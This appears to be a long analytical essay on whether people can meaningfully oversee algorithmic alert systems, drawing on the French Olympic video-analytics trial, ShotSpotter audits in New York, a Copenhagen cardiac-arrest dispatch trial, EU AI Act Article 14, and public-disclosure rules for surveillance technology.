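The police want to be able to use the software day to day, and gave an example from the Games. A stone marten had damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, officers considered using the software to detect approaching intruders, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. A person eventually identified the animal by reviewing the camera footage. The software might have saved that person time, but the ordinary method worked.

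### A limited but real interest

The committee concluded that the software's operational usefulness was "limited but real". It was limited because detection was uneven and very few alerts led to an intervention. The committee considered it real because alerts drew operators' attention to possible risks, and checking a doubtful situation can help prevent an incident even if nobody goes to the scene. Staff mostly wanted to continue, including five of the six railway operators who answered an internal survey, though a police operator said the software was perhaps the future, but not the present.

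The cost is hard to judge from so few cases. The railway's share of the contracts was about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, excluding staff time. A permanent system would spread the set-up costs over many more days. Preventing a single fatal accident could also outweigh the whole amount, but the committee did not estimate how many accidents the interventions had prevented.

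Politicians have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evaluation. In *Amendement N° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued for ending the trial because evaluation had shown the tools to be ineffective, and a committee of the lower house adopted the amendment. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale restored the extension, citing a "positive" record and the tools' operational relevance at large gatherings. During a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a deputy argued against the software by reading out several of the evaluation report's section headings, including one on "uncertain" results for crowd movements. Another heading in the same chapter describes the software's performance as generally satisfactory for intrusion, direction of movement and crowd density.

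Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial. In a separate report, the Assemblée nationale called the tool interesting but said it was too early to assess it. A longer trial is reasonable for intrusion alerts, which produced most of the useful results. The case is much weaker for fires and falls, where the same software would mostly produce more false alerts, so there is little reason to continue until a supplier has better software.

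### Gunshot alerts in New York

Acoustic gunshot detection has the same gap between alerts and useful action, but its alerts send police officers to a street. Microphones around a neighbourhood pick up a loud bang, and software estimates its location from the differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. If the system classes the bang as gunfire, it alerts the police. The best-known product is ShotSpotter, made by the Californian company SoundThinking.

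Chicago's inspector general examined ShotSpotter in 2021 and found that police responding to its alerts rarely recorded evidence of a gun crime. The New York City Comptroller (2024), the city's elected financial watchdog, found that fewer than one alert in five led to a confirmed shooting. In the months that the auditors reviewed in 2022 and 2023, the share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, The Independent reported. In June 2023, about 122 of the 940 alerts that officers responded to, or 13 per cent, matched confirmed shootings.

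The auditors found that the sensors were generally in the precincts with the most confirmed shootings, not in quiet areas where real shootings would be rare. They also found that the police paid the correct amounts and that the company generally met its contract. Part of the problem was that the contract's performance targets focused on missed incidents and did not measure whether alerts led to confirmed shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. A supplier that has to avoid missing shots, and pays no penalty for false alerts, has a good reason to report doubtful sounds as gunshots.

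New York's contract thus favored reducing misses, because those were the errors being counted. The French trial had the opposite bias. Its operators saw the false alerts but rarely learned of the misses, so the trial reduced false alerts.

The company told Smart Cities Dive that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. The main argument in its favour is that a lack of evidence does not prove an alert false. Someone may fire into the air, pick up the cartridge cases and leave before the police arrive, and witnesses may not want to talk. "Unconfirmed" therefore covers both real gunfire that left no trace and false alarms from fireworks or a backfiring car. The 13 per cent is the minimum share of alerts that were correct, and the true share could be much higher.

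That is a good reply to the claim that 87 per cent of the alerts were false, but a weaker defence of their usefulness. Officers who find no victim, witness or cartridge case can do little, even if somebody did fire a gun. Their arrival may reassure residents or discourage another shooting, but the company would need separate evidence of those benefits.

The alerts took up considerable officer time, though not obviously an excessive amount. Joseph and Carrion (2024), in *New report shows NYPD responding to thousands of false alarms via ShotSpotter*, report that officers spent nearly 430 hours investigating alerts in June 2023. That is roughly half an hour per alert, or three and a half hours for each confirmed shooting. Many residents would consider that time well spent if the alert brought help to someone bleeding whom nobody had reported, but an alert adds very little when several neighbours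 have already called 911.

After the audit, the police said ShotSpotter was still important to their work, according to CBS News. The comptroller, Brad Lander, had advised them not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a more thorough review of the tool's performance. He later refused to register an extension, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*. His legal objection was that the police had exceeded the renewal period allowed by procurement rules and lacked the required approvals. He also criticised the incentive to over-report. His refusal does not establish that ShotSpotter is ineffective, because his legal objection concerned how the contract was renewed.

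### What a sound evaluation needs

An evaluation should start with staged events, because they are the simplest way to count misses. Staff leave bags, enter forbidden areas after trains have stopped running, or fire blanks at recorded times and places. They need to run many tests, because software that catches all of 30 staged events could still have a true miss rate of about 10 per cent. The tests should also cover rain, darkness and crowds, since software that finds a suitcase on an empty platform may miss it at rush hour. For gunshot detection, testers should add fireworks and other loud bangs to estimate how many of the unconfirmed alerts are false.

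Operators should not know when the tests will take place. If they do, they will probably watch more closely than usual, and the results will overstate how well the control room performs. Supervisors have to know so they can stop a real emergency response in time.

Staged events can't represent everything that happens in a station, so evaluators also need to review a sample of ordinary footage. A random sample would be inefficient. If RATP's 300 cameras ran around the clock, its 1,222 correct intrusion alerts averaged about one per 118 hours of footage. Reviewers would find more intrusions by concentrating on the places and hours where they are likely, but they would then need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would also have to work quickly or arrange longer storage, because RATP kept the trial's images for only 24 hours.

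A cheaper method is to compare two independent lists of events. Suppose staff report 40 intrusions in a month, the software flags 60 real ones, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

N = (reported by staff × flagged by software) / found by both = (40 × 60) / 30 = 80

The software would then have missed about 20 of the 80, including ten that nobody noticed. The estimate assumes that an event noticed by staff is no more likely than any other to trigger an alert. But obvious events are easier for both staff and software to detect, so the true number of misses is probably higher.

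The random comparison suggested earlier for flood sensors would also show whether camera alerts improve the response. RATP came close to making one, because it could analyse only about 300 cameras at a time and changed the selection every two or three days to suit the Olympic schedule. If it had chosen at random among equally suitable stations, it could have compared stations with and without the software running, at almost no extra cost. The heavy police presence would have affected both groups alike. Evaluators would have to time the response from the start of the event on recorded footage, because stations without the software would have no alert to measure from.

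The list of alert and response times described earlier should also record whether each alert was correct and what anyone who went to the scene did there. Every control room should use the same definitions. The French police had to keep their log by hand in a spreadsheet alongside their other systems, which discourages complete records. Software could fill in the time and type of each alert, so that the operator only has to add the outcome.

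For New York's gunshot alerts, the most important entry would be the time of the first 911 call. If residents had already reported 110 of the roughly 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, the alerts would have revealed only about 12 more, or one for every 36 or so officer hours. If residents had reported only 40, the alerts would have revealed about 80 shootings that the police might otherwise have missed, or one for every five or so officer hours.

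## Can a person check an alert in the time available?

In the French trial, operators had the least time to check alerts at the Cannes film festival in May 2024. The town connected 17 of its cameras to detection software for 13 days and assigned one municipal police officer to each shift, day and night, to deal with the alerts. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software raised 37,194 alerts. The officers dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene.

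The software raised about 119 alerts an hour over the 312 hours of the thirteen days, or two a minute. An officer who never took a break would have had 30 seconds for each if the alerts were evenly spread, which is unlikely at a festival. If half of each day's alerts came in the six busiest hours, the officer on duty then had about 15 seconds for each. The officers left 11,555 alerts unchecked, nearly a third of the total. Even without a break, they could have spent no more than 44 seconds on average on each of the others. The committee does not report whether any of the 11,555 mattered.

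*AI cameras tested in Cannes ahead of Olympics* (The Star, 2024) reports that local authorities had said the cameras would help detect abandoned packages, weapons and people in distress. At the Cannes festival, the cameras worked only for detecting entry into a forbidden zone and movement in the wrong direction. The intruders were all the festival building's own security guards. The weapon detection reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, and it missed some of the guns that police officers were wearing.

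An officer can see in thirty seconds that a supposed gun is an arm, but that is much too short a time to find the cause of an alert in a crowded picture, check a neighbouring camera and log the result by hand, as the Cannes officers had to. They also worked in a separate room from the town's video centre, whose civilian staff knew the cameras well but were not allowed to use the software because the rules restricted it to police officers. The officers described the arrangement as unsustainable and "discouraging".

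The number of alerts can be manageable. The national railway, which used a different supplier and up to about 300 cameras, averaged 28 alerts a day over its part of the trial, and its operators handled them without extra staff.

### What changed by the Christmas market

Cannes used the software again that autumn and winter, at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. By the time of the market, the town had raised the alert threshold and chosen fixed cameras that were not too high and whose resolution suited the software. An electronic log had replaced the handwritten one, and the officer on duty had several screens and could do other work between alerts.

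Officers and managers told the committee that the fall in false alerts had made a decisive difference. Many of the remaining alerts were wrong. Police went to the fairground to check one of them and found that the suspected weapon was a blunt katana someone had won at a stall. It was the only alert from all the Cannes events that officers checked in person.

The committee does not report how many alerts there were at the market, so we cannot tell how many seconds an officer had to check each one or how much of the improvement came from the threshold. The software also ran at the market only from 11 a.m. to 8 p.m., and the crowd there was different.

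A higher threshold increases the risk of missing events, and nobody in Cannes measured that risk. But an alert that an officer has no time to open is in effect a missed event too. If the higher threshold mainly removed alerts that would have gone unopened, it did little harm, but if it removed alerts that officers would have acted on, the drop in alerts looked like an improvement while officers missed more events.

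### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight means a person's real ability to understand, question, overrule or stop a system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes it a design requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the July 2026 amendments, such a system must enable its overseers to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. Finally, the system must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking.

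These measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider can build them in or specify them for the city to carry out. *Article 14* describes oversight as dealing in particular with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that those requirements include accuracy, robustness and data governance. On that reading, a supplier cannot rely on an attentive operator to make up for an inaccurate model.

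The article sets no maximum number of alerts and no minimum time for checking one. It requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably decide that nobody can do so at 119 alerts an hour. But most camera software of the kind used in Cannes falls outside the high-risk class, so the article would protect people who call an emergency line better than people in the street.

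The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, since an operator can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point to an uneven division of responsibility between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. This matters in a control room because the provider designs the screen but the city decides how many cameras one person watches, and a well-designed screen won't help an officer who has far too many cameras to watch.

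The article's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, even though a false match could do the most harm in those uses.

### The case against relying on a human check

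Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such requirements can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

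His argument begins with evidence that people are bad at this kind of checking, both following software when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that predicts reoffending, typically to detain people it had recommended for release.

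Green also argues that if people cannot do the checking, a rule requiring it makes a faulty tool look more trustworthy than it is. A council that would never let unreliable software send police to a street may allow it once told that an officer reviews every alert. The rule also tends to shift blame from the managers who bought the tool to the operator who used it.

Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a reoffending score when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, so it relied on the judges' discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score is useless if it must not change any sentence, and the worries about its accuracy remain if it does.

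The main reply is that oversight works better when it is well designed. Green accepts that better design is likely to help somewhat, but says how much is an open empirical question. He cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after first making a preliminary decision themselves. He also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

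Another reply to Green, which he doesn't consider, is that an operator who receives an alert about a suitcase can look at the suitcase. Much of his evidence is about predictions that can't be checked at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking a camera alert is often easier than spotting the problem unaided, although Green says that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. An operator can confirm in a moment that someone is on a railway track, but noticing that person among 300 cameras without an alert is nearly impossible.

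This reply applies only to alerts that the operator has time to open, and it doesn't help with events the software fails to flag. It also doesn't answer Green's objection to tools that he considers unjust even when they are accurate. Better oversight would make those tools harder to oppose, because the city could point to its careful operators.

### How people respond to a mostly reliable machine

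Psychologists divide automation bias into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

Omission errors are the bigger worry for a control room because they leave no trace on the screen. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, one of the studies Green cites, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that pointed out most events but missed six. Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of those six events, while students with it noticed 59 per cent, because the aid had been right often enough that they stopped looking for themselves.

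The flight simulator experiment is old, and its student subjects are poor stand-ins for experienced operators. But Green reports that later research found the same bias in experts, and that it persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Managers in Cannes, who had a similar concern, told the committee that the town should avoid automating everything and should require its officers to carry out frequent checks to maintain their skills.

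Omission errors, in which operators miss a problem the software didn't flag, could become more common as the software gets more accurate, because operators have fewer reasons to doubt it. A city that buys a better model might therefore need its operators to do more checking of their own when there are no alerts.

### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the best test of alerts under actual time pressure, a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher who answers the call has to recognise it quickly, send an ambulance and a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions.

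During each call, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from what the caller and dispatcher had said so far, and it raised an alert when the probability passed a threshold. A computer then randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group the alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other the system recorded the alert but kept it hidden. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, had instructions either to ignore an alert or to send the full response at once.

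The trial lasted 16 months. Of the 5,242 randomised calls, 654 met all the conditions and involved a cardiac arrest that the national registry later confirmed.

| Result | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

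The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), and the alerts saved no time. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the hidden alert would have appeared in the other group. The alerts seem to have barely changed how dispatchers handled the calls.

The alerts may still have helped. The researchers had planned for 712 calls and a gain of 10 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain. By a standard calculation from the counts, the effect plausibly lies between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 7. If the observed difference of 2.6 points were real, one more patient would benefit for about every 38 correct alerts, which many health services would welcome. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and done better on later calls without them,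 which would hide part of the benefit.

Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent, so the disappointing result did not come from weak software. But about 82 per cent of its alerts were false. A dispatcher who had seen four false alerts for every real one had good reason to trust the caller's voice more than the screen. This distrust is the opposite of automation bias, and it did harm, because dispatchers who had an alert in front of them still failed to recognise 22 arrests.

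If dispatchers in the two groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but also sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances are free and what happens to the other patients, which a dispatcher can hardly work out in the middle of a call.

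Blomberg and colleagues regret that they did not train the dispatchers more, and they recommend work on reducing false alerts. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could have ignored it because of too little training, false alerts or the lack of explanations, and the trial can't separate these causes. The trial also did not vary the time available, so it can't show how much of the problem was haste. Every call in the comparison had triggered an alert, so the trial did not test whether dispatchers became less attentive when the software gave no alert.

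### Limiting the number of alerts

The simplest way to give operators more time is to limit how many alerts each one receives. The limit has to be well below what a person could clear by working nonstop, because alerts bunch together. A textbook queueing formula shows how fast the delays grow:

average wait = check time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the operator's time spent on checking. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some checks take much longer than others. If a check takes one minute on average, the waits before the operator opens an alert are as follows.

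| Alerts an hour | Share of time spent checking | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |

At the Cannes rate of 119 alerts an hour, u would be about 2, and the queue would keep growing for as long as the alerts kept coming. Idle time keeps the wait short, but a manager may think that an operator who is busy half the time is underused, and the idle half can be hard to defend in a budget. The Paris police told the Comité d'évaluation that dealing with alerts required one operator full time, and that they struggled to spare one during a major event.

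A limit on alerts also needs a rule for the alerts that exceed it. Cannes seems to have had no such rule, so whether an officer opened an alert probably depended more on when it arrived than on how serious it was. A city could instead rank the kinds of event and hold back the least serious. It could also turn detection off at hours when nobody is available to respond, which the committee mentions as an option. Letting the threshold rise automatically whenever alerts pile up would be unwise, because the software would then be least sensitive during a real emergency.

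The evidence for limiting alerts per hour is mostly arithmetic, plus what the Cannes officers said. Nobody in the French trial compared how accurately operators judged alerts at different rates, so a city has no measured basis for choosing a limit of 20 an hour over 40.

### A second reviewer

RATP checked alerts in two stages. Operators in a separate room looked at each alert first. When they were unsure, they checked in pairs and looked at neighbouring cameras. If they thought the alert might be real, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. Only 14 of more than 2,000 alerts reached the control room during the Olympics. RATP had a practical reason for using a separate room, as it would have been difficult to fit more screens into the control room.

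The control room never saw what the first operators dismissed. This is a weakness because a second check limited to the alerts they accepted can catch false alerts but not real events they rejected.

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false alerts and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of real ones. If two reviewers judge independently and both must agree before anyone acts, only 1 per cent of false alerts get through, but the city misses 19 per cent of real ones. That trade-off is reasonable before police stop someone because of a face match, but not when a person may be lying on a track. The word "separately" in the AI Act's two-person rule is important because if the second reviewer simply follows the first, the city pays for another person without gaining any accuracy.

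The committee did not measure how much the second stage improved decisions. It leaves open whether operators should check alerts together more systematically.

### Training and testing the operators

Training in the French trial was brief. RATP's operators had about an hour on the software and an additional session on data protection. The Paris police had a two-hour module on the settings and the log but no specific training on civil liberties, which the force said every officer had already covered. The railway gave three two-hour modules, including one on ethics that the law did not require. In Cannes, the supplier held a full-day session before each event.

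Cannes thus had some of the longest training and by far the worst overload. A day of training can't give operators more time to check each alert, but it may help them use the time they have. One railway operator told the committee that false alerts did not bother him because he always understood what had caused them. An operator who knows that puddles can trigger alerts can dismiss such an alert in seconds. Training could teach these causes directly by showing the local cameras' typical mistakes and how often each kind of alert is wrong.

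Neither the French committee nor the Copenhagen researchers tested whether more training improves decisions. Green reports that more training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Supervisors could check whether operators are still paying attention by planting test alerts. A supervisor would insert a clip of a real intrusion among the day's alerts, and the system would log whether the operator recognised it and how quickly. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. A planted alert tests only the operator, whereas leaving a suitcase on a platform also tests the software. London police held weapons up to the cameras at an Underground station after hours for a different purpose, which was to train the software to recognise them.

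Planted alerts would give supervisors more results for judging operators' attention. The railway had seven interventions in 56 days, which is far too few, but one planted alert per shift, at three shifts a day, would have produced 168 results. The system would have to reveal the test before the operator sent anyone out, and each test would take time that a real alert might need. To detect omission errors, the supervisor would also have to plant events in the ordinary camera footage without an alert. None of the organisations in the French trial reported using planted alerts, so the effect of planted alerts on camera operators remains untested there.

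### Showing the reason for an alert

The software in the French trial could mark on the picture what had caused an alert, but only while technicians were adjusting the settings. RATP wanted its operators to have this feature too, but the railway feared that it would sway them. The Cannes police also stressed that officers should search actively.

Research gives some support to the railway's fear. According to Green, people in several experiments trusted recommendations more when they came with explanations, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, explanations had this effect even though they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked.

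But an outline around a suitcase only shows the operator where to look, and leaves them to judge whether the suitcase is dangerous. Railway operators said it was not always easy to find what had triggered an alert, and with 30 seconds for each one, searching could take up much of the available time. For a suspected intruder, the outline seems worth the risk.

For less urgent alerts, a city could use the approach that worked in the experiments on preliminary decisions. The operator would see the plain image and record a first impression before seeing the outline. This takes a few more seconds but keeps the operator's judgement independent. RATP and the railway could settle their disagreement by showing outlines on a random half of alerts and comparing speed and errors, including how often operators overlooked something outside the outline.

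The equivalent on an emergency line would be to display the words that raised the probability. A dispatcher who saw "making a snoring noise" could ask at once whether the patient was breathing normally. That might have made the Copenhagen alerts more persuasive, including the false ones.

### Pausing a camera and reviewing afterwards

Operators need to be able to silence a camera that keeps raising the same false alert. In the French trial they could not do this themselves and had to call on an administrator. Railway operators complained that a representative of the interior ministry had to be present before anyone could switch off a camera or change its detection zone. During the marathon near Cannes, the software had the direction of movement reversed, and technicians fixed it only after the race. The committee thought operators should have had a button to pause one or more cameras for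 a set time.

*Article 14* would require some means of stopping a high-risk system, but stopping the whole system is excessive when one camera out of 300 has a puddle in view. Pausing only that camera is safer if the pause ends automatically and the system records who ordered it and why. Otherwise, a tired operator could leave a platform unwatched all night.

Reviewing alerts afterwards is the only way to find out which ones operators wrongly dismissed. RATP kept a register of malfunctions and analysed each one with its technical staff, but the register covered only the faults people noticed. Finding the others requires checking the images from a random sample of dismissed and unopened alerts.

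The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose a reviewer in Cannes had checked 300 of the 11,555 alerts that officers never handled and found no real emergencies. The true share could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 115 emergencies. If the reviewer had checked 3,000 and found none, the upper limit would fall to about 12. At 30 seconds per alert, this larger review would take 25 hours, compared with the 312 hours that officers spent on duty. The city would have to keep the images long enough for the review, which conflicts with deleting them quickly to protect privacy. Keeping only short clips of the sampled alerts would reduce the conflict.

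### Decisions that cannot wait for a check

All these measures assume that somebody can look before the city acts. This is possible only when

wait in the queue + time to check + time to respond < time until the harm occurs

French railway staff have 20 minutes to look for the owner of an abandoned bag, so they have time to check the cameras carefully. Some work is not urgent. The Comité d'évaluation cites a press report that software in two districts of Antwerp took 3.5 hours to go through footage of illegal rubbish dumping that would have taken an officer 70 hours. An officer could review the results the next morning instead of having to judge a picture in 30 seconds.

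Adaptive traffic signals are at the other extreme. An operator watching timing changes on a screen would provide little real oversight, which instead comes from the limits engineers set beforehand and regular reviews of who has been waiting too long.

| Decision | Check beforehand | Where oversight mainly lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon around an abandoned bag | Yes, within minutes | The operator, then staff at the scene |
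| Police stop after a weapon alert | Yes, even if it takes time | An officer who looks at the picture and can refuse to act |
| Ambulance for a suspected cardiac arrest | A question or two at most | A rule set in advance, the power to cancel, and a review of calls |
| Traffic signal timing | No | Fixed limits and regular review |

The ambulance is the hardest case, because both a delay and a wasted journey can lead to deaths. The Copenhagen service left the decision to the dispatcher, and the alerts changed very little. It could instead send an ambulance automatically when an alert exceeds a set probability, and let the dispatcher call it back. Managers and doctors would then weigh the 28 extra journeys per cardiac arrest in advance, using the figures, and the dispatcher could give more attention to the caller. When few ambulances are available, the rule could send one to a false alert while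 another patient waits, so it would need an exception for shortages.

Green also proposes letting software decide mainly or entirely by itself where it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion. He warns that too much human involvement in such decisions can make them worse. Where the software is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people decide without it. By that standard, no one needs to approve each change made by a reliable traffic signal controller, and software that guesses who in a crowd looks suspicious should have no part in deciding whom to stop.

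He would also require an agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. A control room could easily collect some of that evidence. In Cannes, technicians spent four days adjusting the cameras before the festival crowds arrived. Counting the alerts on the opening day would probably have shown that one officer could not keep up, and a rule agreed beforehand could have specified who then had to turn off some of the detection.

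## Does disclosure make anyone answerable for a wrong or missed alert?

Cannes put up panels about its camera software, modelled on motorway signs, published details on its website and let an independent committee examine the software's alerts. But if one of the 11,555 alerts that its officers never handled at the film festival had shown a real attack, nothing the town published would have settled who had to explain the failure. It could have been the officer on shift, the managers who assigned one person to all the alerts, the company that supplied the software, or the state, which chose the company.

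Publication helps only if somebody can use it to demand an explanation and act on the answer. New York's POST Act gives this role to an inspector general, who must audit the police's surveillance policies every year.

### Three reviews of the New York police

The inspector's first review, the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), covered 36 policies and found that the police had largely complied with the duty to publish them. It also found that the inspector could not audit whether officers followed the policies, because many were too general to compare with what officers did. Many used the same wording about who could see the data and how long the police would keep it, and a policy that allows sharing with unnamed agencies, for example, is hard to break.

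Only five of the 36 policies discussed whether the technology itself might affect some groups more than others. The police did not break the law by leaving this out of the other 31, because the law required them to discuss the effects of the policy, not those of the technology.

The police had also grouped several tools under a single policy, so they could add a new tool to the group and start using it at once, without the usual notice and public comments. In 2023 they introduced five technologies, including a robot dog and GPS trackers that officers attach to moving cars, without issuing a new policy for any of them. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) found that the robot dog should have had its own policy. It accepted that the other four technologies extended existing tools and needed only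 an addendum, but found that the policies still lacked required information.

The police said their new tools were "enhancements" of ones they had already disclosed, according to City & State (2024). But they published a new draft policy when the mayor announced a trial of gun scanners in the subway. The law may therefore work better for purchases already in the news than for ones nobody has noticed.

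The third review, in December 2024, found that the drone policy did not describe everything the fleet could do. The police accepted all ten of the review's recommendations.

By February 2026 the police had rewritten every policy. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists the outcomes of the 15 recommendations from 2022. The police have carried out, partly carried out or accepted in principle eight that they had at first rejected. In between, the council amended the law. The inspector's findings probably helped the council see what to amend, so disclosure contributed, but the changes took more than three years and a second law.

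The inspector's office shrank from 16 staff in 2023 to 9 in January 2025, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Staffing challenges and productivity of OIG-NYPD* (2025). The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Mayor Adams* notes that the parent department's executive management grew from 10 to 16 people while the inspector's office lost staff and money. The department replied that the office had kept up its output, with four reports in each of 2023 and 2024, according to Amsterdam News' *Mayor Eric Adams pressed on NYPD oversight cuts* (2025).

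The two major reports of 2025 covered police posts on social media and a database of alleged gang members. The second examined the database's published policy, but neither was a general review of surveillance policies like the one in 2022. The office still had only an acting head in April 2026. The department said it had been waiting for a new commissioner to appoint the next inspector, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (2026).

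Even a well-staffed inspector would audit only policies. If police stop a New Yorker after a false gunshot alert, she can now read a more detailed policy than in 2022, but she won't learn from it what the microphones picked up on her street or who decided to send the officers.

### Lists with missing entries

New York City's yearly reports on algorithms depend on each agency recognising that it has something to report. A February 2023 audit by the New York State Comptroller, based on four agencies including the police, found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report certain tools, but the city had no general rules on how they should use them.

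A study of a different New York law helps explain why gaps in such lists are hard to detect. The law makes employers publish a bias audit if they use certain hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from 18. An outsider could not tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided that their software fell outside it. A city agency's missing entry is equally ambiguous when the agency itself judges whether a tool materially affects the public.

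European registers have similar gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government and found about 5 per cent of them in the public register. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported that the national collection of algorithm records had 33 entries in January 2025, although central departments by then had to publish them. Cities may do better than these national bodies, though the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen warned in 2021 that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered a limited number of systems and could encourage "ethics theater".

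Figures on how many people read these registers are harder to find. The French camera trial provides one of the few reader counts for any notice of this kind, and the count is very low.

### What the French public could learn and challenge

The railway put up 150 posters in the stations where it used the software, and the Paris police put up 40 near their sites. Each poster listed the events the software was meant to detect and gave a link to more information. During the Olympics, 32 people viewed the railway's web page about the trial. Nobody asked the railway for access to their images. All four organisations in the trial received far fewer requests than they normally do about ordinary cameras.

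The Comité d'évaluation suggested two explanations. People may have missed the posters, some of which were no bigger than A4, or they may have seen them and not felt concerned enough to ask. Its members repeatedly saw even people who knew about the trial walk past the posters. In its survey of 1,005 people, 61 per cent had heard of the trial, but only one in five claimed to know exactly what it involved. Students also interviewed 40 rail passengers, who struggled to tell the software from facial recognition.

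Approval may also have kept complaints down. In the same survey, 81 per cent favoured software that spots risky situations without identifying anyone. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence for or against harm, and a city that cites it as proof that its system is harmless should first check that people know the system exists.

People who did ask for their images had difficulty getting them. Over the whole trial, the railway received 11 requests and granted three, for which staff had to remove other passengers' personal data from 24 video sequences. It turned down the rest because the station was not in the trial or the request lacked enough detail to find the person. Staff have to search by hand, using the date, place and clothing the person describes, before the system deletes the footage. RATP received three requests, all from people the software had never flagged.

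A passenger on the platform cannot tell whether the software has raised an alert about them. This hardly matters if an operator dismisses a false alert, but it matters more if a guard comes to question the passenger. The guard may not mention the software.

Residents could instead ask a court to suspend the prefect's authorisation before the software started. This was impossible for the opening of the Olympics because the authorisation, which the Paris police prefect signed on 25 July 2024, did not appear in the official register until 30 July, and the software went into use on 26 July. The police called the delay an internal failure at a very busy time and said they had made sure it would not happen again.

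The Defender of Rights warned that the problem was wider. In *Amendement N° CL54*, Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues (2025) quote her as saying that authorisations sometimes came too late for a judge to intervene usefully. Several appeared only the day before the software started. The deputies conclude that many uses were illegal, which goes further than their evidence. Publishing an authorisation one day ahead makes a challenge hopeless, but it does not necessarily make the authorisation unlawful. The evaluation committee found one late publication and judged the procedure broadly satisfactory.

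The Defender proposed at least 48 hours between publication and use. That leaves very little time for a legal challenge. Even in the fastest French procedure for protecting basic freedoms, the judge has 48 hours to rule, so an association would have to file its case almost as soon as the authorisation appeared. Martin and colleagues asked for a month, but a committee of the lower house rejected their amendment. A month's notice would be awkward for an event that the police learn of a fortnight ahead, but most concert and football dates are public long before that.

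For ordinary cameras, CNCDH (2024) wants the local commissions that review each request to publish their opinions so that anyone can bring a challenge. It also wants the prefect to be required to get a commission's approval before granting a request. This requirement would help residents who never read official registers, because an outside body would examine the request whether or not anyone complained.

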